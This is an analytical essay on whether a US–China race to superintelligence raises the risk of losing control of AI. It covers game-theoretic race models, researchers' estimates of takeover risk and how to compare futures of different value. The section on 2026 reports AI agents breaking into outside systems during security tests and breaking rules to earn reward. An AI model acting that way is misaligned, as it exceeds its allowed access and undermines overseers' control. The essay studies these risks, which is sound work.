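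Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher who has written a paper on the subject with the article's journalist, calls the idea of a race to decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction". He thinks it could become true because people believe it. For example, the article reports that the American government published a plan just before a 2025 conference in Shanghai whose first line described a race for "global dominance" in AI. A Chinese participant at the conference said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. American companies have also gained from the idea of a race. In 2017, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that the warning was a sales pitch.

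In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, Ó hÉigeartaigh sets out what a lasting lead would require, including AI that speeds up AI research and an advantage that the leader can maintain indefinitely. He considers it plausible that AI will eventually reach that point, but he disputes the claim that both countries are already racing towards it.

However, according to an article in The Wire China, it is a misconception that China is "not AGI-pilled", and the mistake comes from Beijing's emphasis on using AI for economic growth. A government can promote AI in factories while its companies pursue AGI. Thompson reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is devoted to building AGI, according to a leaked transcript of a May 2026 meeting with investors. Chorzempa says Moonshot has the same goal. Chinese companies spend far less than American ones, but that could be due more to a shortage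 of chips and money than to a lack of ambition.

Much of the disagreement goes away if we separate the companies from the state, and AGI from superintelligence. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab finds that Chinese researchers tend to expect AGI to emerge slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world, rather than from a sudden explosion of software. If so, Chinese companies want to match the American frontier and the government mostly wants economic growth and political stability, which means China is competing hard in AI but not in the race that Aschenbrenner describes.

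Beijing's approach could change quickly. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* thinks that treating AI as a normal technology could be "three months away from being spectacularly wrong", and doesn't doubt that Beijing would change course if something frightened it. Shih's argument implies that it would then slow AI development. But a frightened government might also decide that it couldn't let the Americans get there first, and put all its chips into a single national project. If Beijing held back a finished model because of doubts about the model's goals, rather than its answers on topics such as Tiananmen, that would be good evidence for Shih's argument. If it ordered the leading companies to pool their chips, that would be evidence of the race American officials have been describing.

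## How much racing raises the risk of losing control

A race to superintelligence between the United States and China would probably raise the risk of losing control of it, but nobody has measured by how much. No past race is similar enough to serve as a test. The evidence consists of mathematical models, researchers' guesses and the behaviour of competing AI companies.

The break-even formula uses the risk that racing adds, but most published estimates give only the total risk. If the chance of losing control is 20% at a careful pace and 25% in a race, racing adds 5 percentage points.

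### How hurry makes accidents more likely

Rendall and colleagues think building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely. If they are right, every precaution a country takes slows it down relative to a country that skips it.

In a race, safety researchers would have less time with each generation of AI, and they may have little even without one. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, expects progress to speed up sharply once AI matches the best human AI researchers. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032*, he guesses that four or five years of progress could then fit into one. At that rate, rivals would make as much progress during a three-month safety test as they now make in a year or more. A race wouldn't be the only cause of this acceleration, but it would make companies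 less willing to slow down once the acceleration began.

Testing would probably suffer too. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage says that fierce competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security. He expects the consequences to grow as the technology advances, from flawed consumer products to catastrophic security failures. His essay appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues.

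A race also encourages secrecy. If a government hides its best systems, fewer outsiders can find their faults, and the public can't debate the risks. Some secrecy makes AI safer, because a stolen model could end up with someone more reckless. But a company can guard its model and still publish its test results, and a race discourages it from publishing them.

Rivals are also less likely to share safety research or warn each other about accidents, so each may repeat the other's mistakes.

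These problems get worse as more developers join the race, because the least cautious one can decide the outcome for everyone. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 study that counted 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, some of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Suppose five developers each have a 10% chance of mistaking a dangerous system for a safe one. If their mistakes are independent, there is a 41% chance that at least one will release a dangerous system.

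Racing can reduce the risk, though, if it puts a careful developer ahead of a careless one. In an earlier illustration, the chance of losing control was 10% under an American lead and 25% under a Chinese one. If racing cut the chance of a Chinese lead from 40% to 20% and changed nothing else, the overall risk would fall from 16% to 13%. But the benefit would disappear if the race raised the risk under an American lead from 10% to about 14%. The race would probably make Chinese developers less careful too.

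### A race between two teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, calculated how far rational competitors would lower their safety standards to win. In their model, each team has a random level of capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level builds the first AI. That AI works as intended with probability equal to the winner's *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

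A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and its rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between them. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, and one with an enmity of 1 thinks its rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. Enmity is therefore the value gap as the competitors see it.

In the simplest case, neither team knows how capable either of them is. Suppose both have chosen safety level *s*, and one considers lowering its own by a small amount, ε. This raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth *s* to the team and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the difference is *se*, and the expected gain is ε*se*/µ. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster, which costs it ε/2. It stops lowering its standards when the gain equals the cost:

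*s* = µ / 2*e*

The safety level can't exceed 1, so there is no risk at all if µ is at least 2*e*.

With a spread of 1 and an enmity of 1, if both teams have a safety level of 80%, either can cut it by one percentage point, gaining 0.8 points and losing 0.5, so both keep cutting. They stop at 50%, where the gain has fallen to 0.5 and only matches the loss, which leaves a 50% chance of disaster. With an enmity of 0.6, they stop at 83%, which leaves a risk of about 17%.

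The table gives the risk of disaster for a spread of 1, using the paper's formulas. The last column is for five teams, each of which has a lower chance of winning and so loses less by cutting safety.

| Enmity | Two teams, capabilities unknown | Two teams, capabilities known to both | Five teams, capabilities unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 80% |
| 0.8 | 38% | 59% | 75% |
| 0.6 | 17% | 48% | 67% |
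| 0.5 | 0% | 42% | 60% |

In the first of these cases, the risk rises from zero to 50% as enmity doubles, with no change in the technology. People who believe a rival's victory would be intolerable therefore add to the danger. Bessent's remark that "there is no day after tomorrow" if Beijing wins implies an enmity close to 1. The model assumes both sides feel the same enmity, so the risk also depends on how Chinese leaders would regard an American victory.

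The belief may still be true, but a larger value gap affects both sides of the break-even comparison. It makes a Chinese lead worse and, if the two governments act on it, also makes the race more dangerous.

Even bitter enemies would do better to agree on safety. With an enmity of 1, each team can expect a score of 0.5 if both choose full safety, because each has an even chance of winning and nobody causes a disaster. If they compete, each can expect only 0.25. They compete anyway because neither can trust the other to choose full safety.

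The 50% figure isn't a forecast, because nobody knows the real spread of capability. If the spread were 2 instead of 1, two teams that didn't know their capabilities would choose full safety even with an enmity of 1. The danger is greatest when cutting corners helps a team more than capability does. The teams in the model also can't choose whether to build AI, and they choose their safety level only once.

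### Whether it helps to know who is ahead

More information makes this race more dangerous. Suppose both teams know that one is ahead by an amount Δ. To overtake it, the second team would have to choose a safety level more than Δ below the leader's. That isn't worth the risk if the leader's safety level is Δ/*e* or lower, so the leader chooses Δ/*e*. A leader that knows it is only slightly ahead therefore has to take large risks to stay ahead, while a team that doesn't know the race is close has less reason to take them.

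The formula partly supports the argument that a country should build a lead and then use it to be safer. With an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 30%, and one that is 0.6 ahead chooses 60%. But halving the enmity has the same effect as doubling the lead. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects, though sharing discoveries might also narrow the lead.

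The United States and China have only partial knowledge of each other's AI capabilities. Their governments and companies publish estimates of the gap, but neither country can see the other's unreleased models.

### What later models add

Real competitors can wait, learn and react to each other. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, allows for this by modeling two states that gradually learn more about a technology and decide when to use it. In the model, the state in second place is most dangerous when it is both hostile and close behind. It knows that it will probably lose a careful race, so it gambles on using the risky technology. If it catches up, it has less need to gamble and the risk falls. A state that is far behind, or only moderately hostile, doesn't use the technology unless it catches up.

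A modest increase in the American lead might make China more reckless, though a very large lead might persuade it to stop competing. The current lead of four to nine months is hardly large enough to do that.

They also found that safety research can raise the risk of disaster. Suppose two governments are using an AI system with a 5% chance of disaster because a more powerful one has a 30% chance. Researchers then cut the powerful system's risk to 15%, and both governments decide that it is now worth using. The risk the world faces has risen from 5% to 15%. This is a problem mainly when governments are avoiding the most dangerous systems. If they are already using them, safety research makes everyone safer.

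*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, RAND, 2025) examines when two countries would choose to hold back. Suppose that reaching AGI first is worth 100 to a country and reaching it second is worth 20. If both are cautious, each has an even chance of being first. If only one speeds up, its chance rises to 80%, which is worth an extra 24. It will speed up if it thinks the shared risk lowers its payoff by less than 24, and both countries are then in a prisoner's dilemma. If the risk lowers its payoff by more than 24, it has no reason to speed up as long as its rival is also cautious.

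In this model, a country is always better off racing if its rival is already racing. That result assumes that the shared risk is the same whether one country races or both do. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the countries' choices could change if two countries racing were more dangerous than one.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a model written in response to Amodei's September essay. In the model, two companies choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the most capable AI gets ahead of what safety research can handle, the companies face a continuing risk of a disaster that would end both their profits. A pause doesn't remove this risk until safety research catches up. When the risk is low, the companies race. When it is high, the leader slows down out of self-interest, even without a law or a treaty. At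 intermediate levels of risk, either can happen, depending on what each company expects the other to do.

The companies in this model care only about their profits, so companies that also cared about human lives would be more willing to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that cooperation becomes possible when existential risks build up over time. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a race in which a lead is less likely to bring victory when the technology is more uncertain, which weakens the case for racing.

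Fudenberg and Koh disagree with Armstrong and colleagues about whether racing is safer when rivals know each other's progress. They find that a slow pace is harder to maintain if companies can hide their latest models, because a company that speeds up in secret can build a large lead before its rival responds. The results differ because teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose only once, so knowing that the race is close tempts them to take risks. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can respond to each other, so knowing a rival's progress lets each slow down without fear of a surprise. Their model is closer to the real situation, so openness about unreleased models would probably reduce the risk on balance.

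In all these models, competitors act on their beliefs about the risk, so a president who considers the danger a hoax will race however great it is. Evidence about the risk is therefore valuable in itself, especially if both governments trust it. But the models show only whether each factor raises or lowers the risk. Their numbers are illustrative, so we can't use them to determine whether racing adds 2 percentage points to the risk or 40.

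### Researchers' estimates

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) has come closest to estimating how the risk depends on effort. It describes what people could do about misalignment with different amounts of political support.

| Plan | Who acts | What they have to work with |
|---|---|---|
| A | Many countries, under a strong international agreement | About 10 years, with slow and controlled progress |
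| B | The US government | A lead of 1–3 years |
| C | The leading AI company | A lead of 2–9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company | A limited share of the company's computing power |

He puts the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, where there is even less support than in Plan D. These are one researcher's judgements, but the 68-point gap shows how much he thinks people's choices matter.

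Racing would explain only part of that gap. A company with no rivals could still neglect safety, and a government might neglect it because it didn't believe in the danger. Racing mainly affects how much time is available. It rules out Plan A, which needs cooperation, and the current US lead is too short for Plan B. That leaves Plan C at best, even if the US government took the danger seriously.

Greenblatt has also guessed that a developer who spent about 5% more on safety than its commercial interests required might still face a 50% chance of takeover. Another guess, from an online debate about safety research, is that a huge amount of ordinary research, done very well, could cut the risk from 50% to 5%. A race that prevented a tenth of that reduction would add 4.5 percentage points to the risk, and one that prevented all of it would add 45. Carlsmith's example, in which a race raises the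 risk of extinction from 10% to at least 50%, is near the top of this range, but he chose his figures only to illustrate an argument.

Much of this research is easier with powerful AI systems to experiment on, so an extra month near the end may be worth more than one now. A country could in theory hurry at first and slow down later, but it would have to slow down just when AI was becoming most valuable and its rival most alarmed.

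Surveys of experts are less useful for this purpose. In the 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 2,778 AI researchers on average gave an even chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. More than half thought that technological progress was at least as likely as not to become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks. If so, safety researchers would have very little time. But respondents could expect all this with or without a race, so we can't tell from their answers how much a race would add to the risk. The survey is also three years old, and AI has since advanced much faster than many respondents probably expected.

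### What companies did in 2026

Three episodes in 2026 give some idea of how competition affects safety in practice.

The first is Anthropic's decision to drop its promise about safety measures. Keeping such a promise puts a company at a disadvantage when competitors haven't made it. If even a company with a reputation for caution won't accept that disadvantage, companies are unlikely to keep voluntary commitments in a closer race. But a company can drop a promise without doing less safety work, and Anthropic has also agreed to admit independent evaluators.

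The second episode was a series of break-ins by AI systems. Rendall and colleagues cite the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as evidence that AI systems will knowingly break rules to earn a reward. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had ignored evidence that their surroundings were real.

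These cases show that control is already imperfect, which makes the total risk look higher. They are weaker evidence about racing, because careful people also misconfigure tests, though people in a hurry are more likely to. The companies disclosed what happened, and a more secretive race between governments would put that openness at risk.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence that competition doesn't always override safety. Reuters reported in September that the company had planned to release the model in October but shelved it because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. OpenAI did this in the middle of intense competition, but it only had to wait until November to release a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra. A delay of many months would have been a harder test. Shelving a model that could help build its successor would also have been harder, because it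 would have slowed the company's research as well as its sales.

All three cases involve competition between companies, most of them American, and that competition would continue even if China had no AI industry. Rivalry with China adds to it, mainly by giving politicians a reason to reject rules that would bind every company equally. The rivalry might also have effects that commercial competition doesn't, such as moving AI research into secret government projects.

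### What caution costs

The less a precaution costs, the less a country gains by skipping it. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander estimated the cost of the safety laws under discussion in 2025, which required companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could cause mass casualties. He assumed the testing would cost a company about $25 million, roughly a thousandth of the tens of billions it would spend training its next model. People at AI companies told him the true cost, including delays and staff, might be ten times as much, or 1% of training costs. He thought later demands, such as outside audits, might add another 1%.

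Alexander credited the United States with ten times China's computing power, which he considered equal to a lead of one to two years. Extra costs of 2% would reduce the ratio from 10 to about 9.8. By his conversion, that would shorten the lead by three to six days.

Alexander also considered the possibility that he was wrong by a factor of ten and that there would eventually be ten such rules. If each added 10% to costs and the effects compounded, the United States would lose about five to ten months, which is roughly its whole lead today. So the objection to slowing down is weak against any single such rule but could apply to a long series of expensive ones. He pointed out that selling China advanced chips would do far more damage, cutting the American advantage in computing power to about two to one.

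His estimate covers only the cost of obeying particular laws. Nobody knows how much it would take to make superintelligence safe, and Greenblatt's Plan A allows ten years for it. A country gains almost nothing by skipping the cheap tests, so skipping them would be foolish even in a close race. But safety and speed do conflict when a test reveals a problem that would take many months to fix.

### How a race could start a war

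A race could also lead to war, and that risk counts against racing along with the added risk of losing control.

Rendall and colleagues describe several ways racing could raise the risk of losing control. Armies would automate faster, leaving leaders less time to think in a crisis. A country losing ground might even let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons, although several countries have given assurances that they would not. The Soviet "dead hand" system, which automated part of the decision to retaliate, is a precedent.

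AI is also harder to count than missiles or aircraft, so two countries could each believe they were stronger. One might enter a confrontation without knowing that the other had already hacked its defences. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips also comes from Taiwan, where a crisis between the United States and China is already possible.

The greatest danger may be that a country attacks because it expects to fall permanently behind. James Fearon, writing in the collection with Brundage, thinks nuclear deterrence would survive because an attacker couldn't rehearse a disarming first strike under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, change its routines and keep vital systems off any network. But Karl Mueller argues in the same collection that leaders who wrongly believed their deterrent was about to fail might still attack.

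China and the United States may not go to war to stop each other from building superintelligence. Both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either bombing the other's data centres over what might look like ordinary commercial research. Rendall and colleagues add that politicians may not take superintelligence seriously enough to fight over it. This makes a preventive war less likely but an accident more likely, because politicians who dismiss superintelligence won't prepare to control it. Warnings about its power could make war more likely, especially if they emphasise military domination more than the danger to everyone.

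Sarah Kreps thinks a faster race might be safer. She argues that the most dangerous time is the period before AGI, when neither side knows what the other has, and that a quick, open race would shorten that period and give both sides a clearer idea of the risks. She may be right about the danger of uncertainty, but governments in a race have strong reasons to hide what they are doing, so a fast race is unlikely to be open. A shorter period before AGI would also leave less time for safety research, so her proposal could reduce the risk of war while raising the risk of losing control.

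Mueller says a country can discourage attacks on its AI facilities by protecting them, threatening to retaliate, or reassuring its rival by sharing information or technology. Threats work poorly against sabotage or hacking, because it may be unclear who was responsible. Protection can also conflict with reassurance, because hiding data centres makes it harder for others to check that the country is holding back.

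*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI systems more resilient and prepare defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. If that worked, American leaders would have less to fear from falling a few months behind, and so less reason to strike first or cut corners on safety.

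## How human-led futures compare with human extinction

The calculations so far have valued a loss of control at zero and a China-led future at some fraction of a US-led one. Some people who favour restraint go further and believe that all human-run futures are far closer in value to one another than to extinction. If they are right, preventing even permanent rule by the Chinese Communist Party would be a poor reason to accept a much higher risk that everyone dies.

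A simple choice can test this claim. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) measures the value of a future by the gambles it would be worth turning down. If extinction is worth 0 and a US-led future is worth 1, a China-led future is worth more than 0.5 if a guarantee of it would be better than a coin toss between the other two. It would then be closer to the US-led future than to extinction, with a value gap below 50%. To be "far closer", it would have to be worth perhaps 0.9, which would make it better than a gamble with an 89% chance of the US-led future and an 11% chance of extinction.

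Someone can think a gamble has the better prospects and still consistently refuse it. As MacAskill points out, they might also believe it is wrong to take large risks on other people's behalf.

### What survivors keep

One argument for preferring human-led futures to extinction is that survivors can improve things. Since the beginning of agriculture, most people have lived in societies with some mixture of slavery, the subjugation of women and brutal punishment, and often even the victims didn't see these as wrong. If humanity had died out in 1700, nobody would have abolished these practices. Anyone at that time who judged the future by their own society would have badly underestimated the value of survival.

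Another argument is that most people under harsh regimes find their lives worth living. China's middling happiness scores are consistent with this, and outsiders tend to underestimate how much people with hard lives value them. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health. The people who made decisions for them underestimated how much they wanted to live. Elderly patients are in a different position from political prisoners, but the study is a reason to be cautious about judging from a distance that someone else's life isn't worth living.

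Extinction, by contrast, ends everything that anyone values, in China as well as in America, and leaves nobody to correct the mistake.

These arguments are weaker for a permanent dictatorship. If AI did lock a regime in, survivors would lose much of their chance to improve it. If their lives were worth living, their future would have a value above 0, but that value could still be only 0.1. The claim holds only if that future is worth more than half of what people would have had otherwise.

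### Tyranny as an existential catastrophe

The philosophers who developed the idea of existential risk never limited it to extinction. In a 2002 paper, Nick Bostrom sorted existential risks into "bangs", "crunches", "shrieks" and "whimpers". A bang is a sudden disaster that wipes out intelligent life. In a shriek, civilisation reaches very advanced technology but achieves only a narrow part of what is possible and desirable. His examples include a flawed superintelligence and a repressive world government. In 2013 he replaced these categories with four others. One of them, "flawed realisation", covers a civilisation that reaches its full technological powers in a way that is dismally and permanently flawed.

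In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord groups "unrecoverable dystopia" with extinction and the permanent collapse of civilisation. A small group might force such a world on everyone else. People might also be stuck in a world that nobody wants, or might want a world that is much worse than they realise.

Under both philosophers' definitions, permanent tyranny over the whole world is an existential catastrophe. But some existential catastrophes can be worse than others. A future that achieves a tenth of humanity's potential is one, but it is still better than a future that achieves nothing.

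Bostrom and Ord also compare the future with humanity's potential rather than with what the United States would achieve. In the earlier example where moral progress stopped under either country, both futures might count as catastrophes by their standard, even though the China-led one would be worth 0.83 on the scale used here.

### How a good future could lose most of its value

MacAskill thinks humanity has a better than 80% chance of surviving this century, but that if it survives, its future will probably be worth less than 10% of the best it could feasibly achieve. If the figures are exactly 80% and 10%, removing every risk to survival would add 2% of the best future's value, while making the surviving futures as good as possible would add 72%.

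MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse give a reason to expect such a low figure. The value of a future may be more like a product of several factors than a sum, so one bad mistake could remove most of it. For example, people could be rich, free and happy but treat vast numbers of digital minds as property, or let whoever first reached other star systems keep them forever. In their toy model, a future's value is the product of five factors, each a random number between 0 and 1. The factors average 0.5, but their product averages only about 0.03.

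In this model, if two surviving futures are independent, there is about an 81% chance that the worse one has less than half the value of the better one. This is a serious problem for the claim that all human-led futures are close in value.

But a US-led and a China-led future wouldn't be independent. Both countries farm animals on an enormous scale, and both might treat digital minds badly. Suppose each future lost nine-tenths of its possible value through the same mistakes, and they differed only in freedom, which multiplied the remaining value by 0.8 in the US-led future and 0.6 in the China-led one. They would be worth 0.08 and 0.06 of the best possible future. The China-led future would still be worth 0.75 of the US-led one, because the shared mistakes reduce both values by the same proportion.

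*Better Futures* therefore gives a good reason to think that human-led futures could differ greatly, but it doesn't show how much these two differ. MacAskill does give one reason to prefer a future in which many people share power, which is that people with different moral views can bargain. For example, those who want to preserve nature could keep some planets wild while others filled theirs with cities, whereas a dictator of any nationality would have no one to bargain with.

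A reviewer objects in *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* that the toy model leaves out futures of negative value, which the reviewer thinks we could easily produce. A participant in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* points out that a future worth only a hundred-thousandth of the best one sounds barren but could be far better than the present world.

If a happy, peaceful world were worth a hundred-thousandth of the best future, this measure would make it right to prefer a gamble with a 99.99% chance of extinction and a 0.01% chance of the best future to that world. Many people would take this as a reason to reject the measure. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their conclusion isn't intuitively obvious, but think the alternatives have worse problems.

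### Small differences in human values

A common argument for fearing AI is that human values are fragile. In a 2009 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a powerful system with almost all of our values could still produce a worthless future. If its values included happiness but not an aversion to boredom, for example, it might repeat one perfect moment forever.

In his series on otherness and control, Carlsmith notes that this reasoning tends to extend from AI to people. If slightly wrong values ruin the future when pursued with enough power, then few humans can be trusted to reshape the universe either. *Deep Atheism, Existential Optimism, and the Fork in the Fragility of Value*, a summary of Carlsmith's argument, says the question then becomes how much people's values differ.

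If values are that fragile, a future designed by one leader could be nearly worthless by most Americans' standards, whether that leader is Chinese or American. The argument gives us reason to fear anyone with unlimited power and a single vision, but little reason to single out China.

The natural reply is that people resemble one another much more than they resemble AI. We have similar brains and needs, nearly all of us grew up among other people, and few of us pursue one goal and nothing else. Even a selfish ruler would probably want some happy people around. MacAskill accepts that human-led futures might be more like one another than like AI-led ones, but he still expects them to differ greatly in value. The reply is more convincing for a ruler who is content to live in a palace than for one who uses superintelligence to make every mind like his own.

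### Counting future people

The ranking also depends on what makes one future better than another. On a total view, the better future is the one with the greater sum of everyone's wellbeing, so extinction is terrible mainly because of all the people who would never live.

On the same view, two futures in which humanity survives can differ greatly in value. Humanity's descendants might be able to reach 20 billion galaxies, so a wonderful society that settled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of what was possible. Someone who holds this view may care less about free speech in this century than about how much of space each country would settle and who would live there. If the Party settled as much of space as the Americans, and the people there had lives four-fifths as good, its future would be worth four-fifths as much as the American one. If only one of the two countries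 wanted to settle other galaxies, the other's future would be worth almost nothing by comparison, and it isn't obvious which country would want to settle them.

Other people think there is a limit to how good a future can be, so settling a few more galaxies adds little once enough people are living well. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a free and happy society of 100 billion people around our own sun. As an illustration, they value it at 0.8 of the best future on views with such a limit, and at 0.0001 on a view without one.

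The claim that human-led futures are close in value is strongest if there is a low limit on how good a future can be, because both countries could get near it. Moorhouse and MacAskill find views with such a limit hard to defend. On one version, a tiny change in the balance of good and bad could take a civilisation spread over countless stars from no better than extinction to nearly perfect.

### Counting only people alive now

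In a 2026 paper, Bostrom considers only what would be best for people who already exist. He assumes they have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching it at once would therefore raise their life expectancy unless it had more than about a 97% chance of killing everyone, since 3% of 1,400 years is roughly 40. Bostrom compares this to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease.

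An average doesn't show how years of life are divided among people. It would be the same if superintelligence were certain to kill 97% of people and the rest lived for 1,400 years, which few would accept. Bostrom's later models are more cautious and allow for people who value each extra year less the more years they have.

He also asks how long to wait if waiting makes AI safer. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth of its value each year, the best delay under his basic formula is about eight months. If the risk starts at 50%, the best delay is about nine years.

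The formula probably exaggerates the harm of a short delay. To match an average of 40 remaining years, it uses a death rate of 2.5% a year. But Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.75% a year, the rate Carlsmith uses. At that rate, the eight-month delay becomes about 11 years. This overcorrects, because people get older while they wait, but it means that even someone who cares only about existing people could reasonably support a pause of a few years.

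Bostrom advises moving quickly until AGI is possible and then perhaps pausing briefly, once researchers can study the finished system. He thinks one of the safer ways to pause is for the leading developer to use up some of its lead. He suggests that if American and Chinese projects were level, the two countries might agree to suspend large training runs for a limited time.

He doesn't consider which country should lead, but his figures allow a rough comparison. If China shared its medicine with the world and life was 90% as good as under American leadership, a China-led future would be worth 0.9 times as much to people alive today as an American-led one. If China gave the medicine only to its own citizens, foreigners would live for 40 more years instead of 1,400, and the figure for them would be about 0.03. Keeping foreigners' lives that short would probably require China to stop every other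 country from developing the same treatments.

The main objection to this reasoning is that it ignores nearly everyone who might ever live, which Carlsmith calls "a morally glaring omission". In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as mostly in favour of rushing and finds that position abhorrent, even though at 58 he would be among the people with less time to wait. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, a defender replied that they wouldn't endorse this view all things considered, but thought it might still deserve some votes in a "moral parliament", in which each ethical theory has a say.

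### Valuing freedom in itself

Permanent rule by the Party looks worse to people who value freedom for its own sake. If only pleasant experiences matter, a dictator could make up for lost freedom by keeping everyone content. If getting what you want matters, he could use AI to design people who wanted whatever he gave them. Neither outcome would satisfy someone who thinks a good life requires making your own choices.

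How much worse a China-led future looks depends on whether other goods can compensate for lost freedom. Suppose people in both futures are equally happy, but those under the Party have only a tenth as much freedom. If happiness and freedom each contribute half of a future's value, the China-led future is worth 55% as much as the freer one. If value is instead the product of the two, because happiness is worth little without freedom, the China-led future is worth 10% as much.

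Valuing freedom isn't enough to justify ranking tyranny as worse than extinction, because extinct people have no freedom either. To rank it as worse, someone has to think that living under tyranny is bad enough to outweigh everything good in people's lives.

### Futures worse than extinction

On views that focus on preventing suffering, a future can score below 0, meaning it is worse than extinction. MacAskill personally estimates that something bad should count about 4 to 10 times as much as something equally good. Suppose a US-led future contained 100 units of good and 5 of bad, and a permanent Chinese dictatorship contained 80 and 15. If the US-led future is worth 1, the dictatorship is worth 0.25 when bad things count four times as much and −1.4 when they count ten times as much. Above 20 times, even the US-led future is worse than extinction, and the scale no longer works because it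 assumes the opposite.

The fear has some basis when a ruler has absolute power. MacAskill thinks that people who become dictators are more likely than others to be sadistic or psychopathic, and that one might torture his enemies for entertainment. This applies to an American dictator as much as to a Chinese one. Judging a future under such a ruler to be worse than extinction still wouldn't give anyone the right to cause extinction. MacAskill thinks it is probably more important to make good futures better than to prevent the very worst ones, though he is far from certain.

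The table puts these views on the same scale. The middle column gives the value of permanent Party rule over the whole world. The last column gives the value gap if that outcome has a 20% chance in a China-led transition and the other outcomes are worth 0.95 on average. All the values are illustrative.

| Ethical view | Value of permanent Party rule over the world | Value gap for a China-led transition |
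|---|---|---|
| Total wellbeing, if both futures make similar mistakes | 0.8 | 8% |
| Total wellbeing, if only the US-led future keeps making moral progress | 0.2 | 20% |
| People alive now, if China shares its medicine | 0.9 | 6% |
| People alive now outside China, if it doesn't | 0.03 | 23% |
| Freedom as one good among several | 0.55 | 13% |
| Freedom as a condition for other goods | 0.1 | 22% |
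| Suffering counted ten times as heavily | −1.4 | 52% |

In four of the seven rows, permanent Party rule is closer in value to extinction than to a US-led future, so the claim that all human-led futures are close together fails in those rows. But a China-led transition wouldn't always lead to permanent Party rule. On average, it is worth more than half as much as a US-led one in every row except the last. If permanent Party rule were worth 0.1, its probability would have to exceed 53% to bring the average below half.

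Many people are unsure which of these theories is right, and they can't average them because the theories have no common unit of value. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a cautious option, which usually leads to the happy society around our sun, with an ambitious one, which has a 70% chance of a nearly perfect future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. They tried three ways of weighing the theories. One strongly favoured the cautious option, another slightly favoured it and the third strongly favoured the ambitious option. A country that risks extinction to secure a future under its own leadership is choosing something much like the ambitious option.

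### The value of a world run by misaligned AI

A world run by misaligned AI might not be worth exactly 0 either. MacAskill notes that an AI that killed everyone would probably go on to build a civilisation of its own. That civilisation might have considerable value if its members could have good lives, but it could be worse than an empty planet if they suffered. MacAskill also thinks there is about a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe if intelligent life never returned to Earth. An AI civilisation would probably stop them, even if they would have created a better civilisation.

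Bostrom says it is far from certain that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone. By his figures, if it let 3% of people live for 1,400 years, average life expectancy would be about the same as if nobody had built it. But permanently losing control of their future would still be a great loss for the survivors on any view that values freedom.

Let *a* be the value of a world run by misaligned AI. Losing control then costs 1 − *a* instead of 1. If racing adds 10 percentage points to the risk, the harm is 10 points when *a* is 0, 6 points when it is 0.4, and 15 points when it is −0.5. The earlier formula for the harm of a Chinese lead becomes:

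(*c* − *u*) × (1 − *a*) + (1 − *c*) × *g*

In the earlier example, a Chinese lead raised the risk from 10% to 25% and the value gap was 30%. Raising *a* from 0 to 0.4 in that example cuts the harm of a Chinese lead from 37.5 points to 31.5. The carelessness term shrinks, but the harm of the Party's rule stays the same. People who mainly fear Chinese rule therefore have a stronger case for racing if the AI world would be valuable, whereas a terrible AI world would favor restraint.

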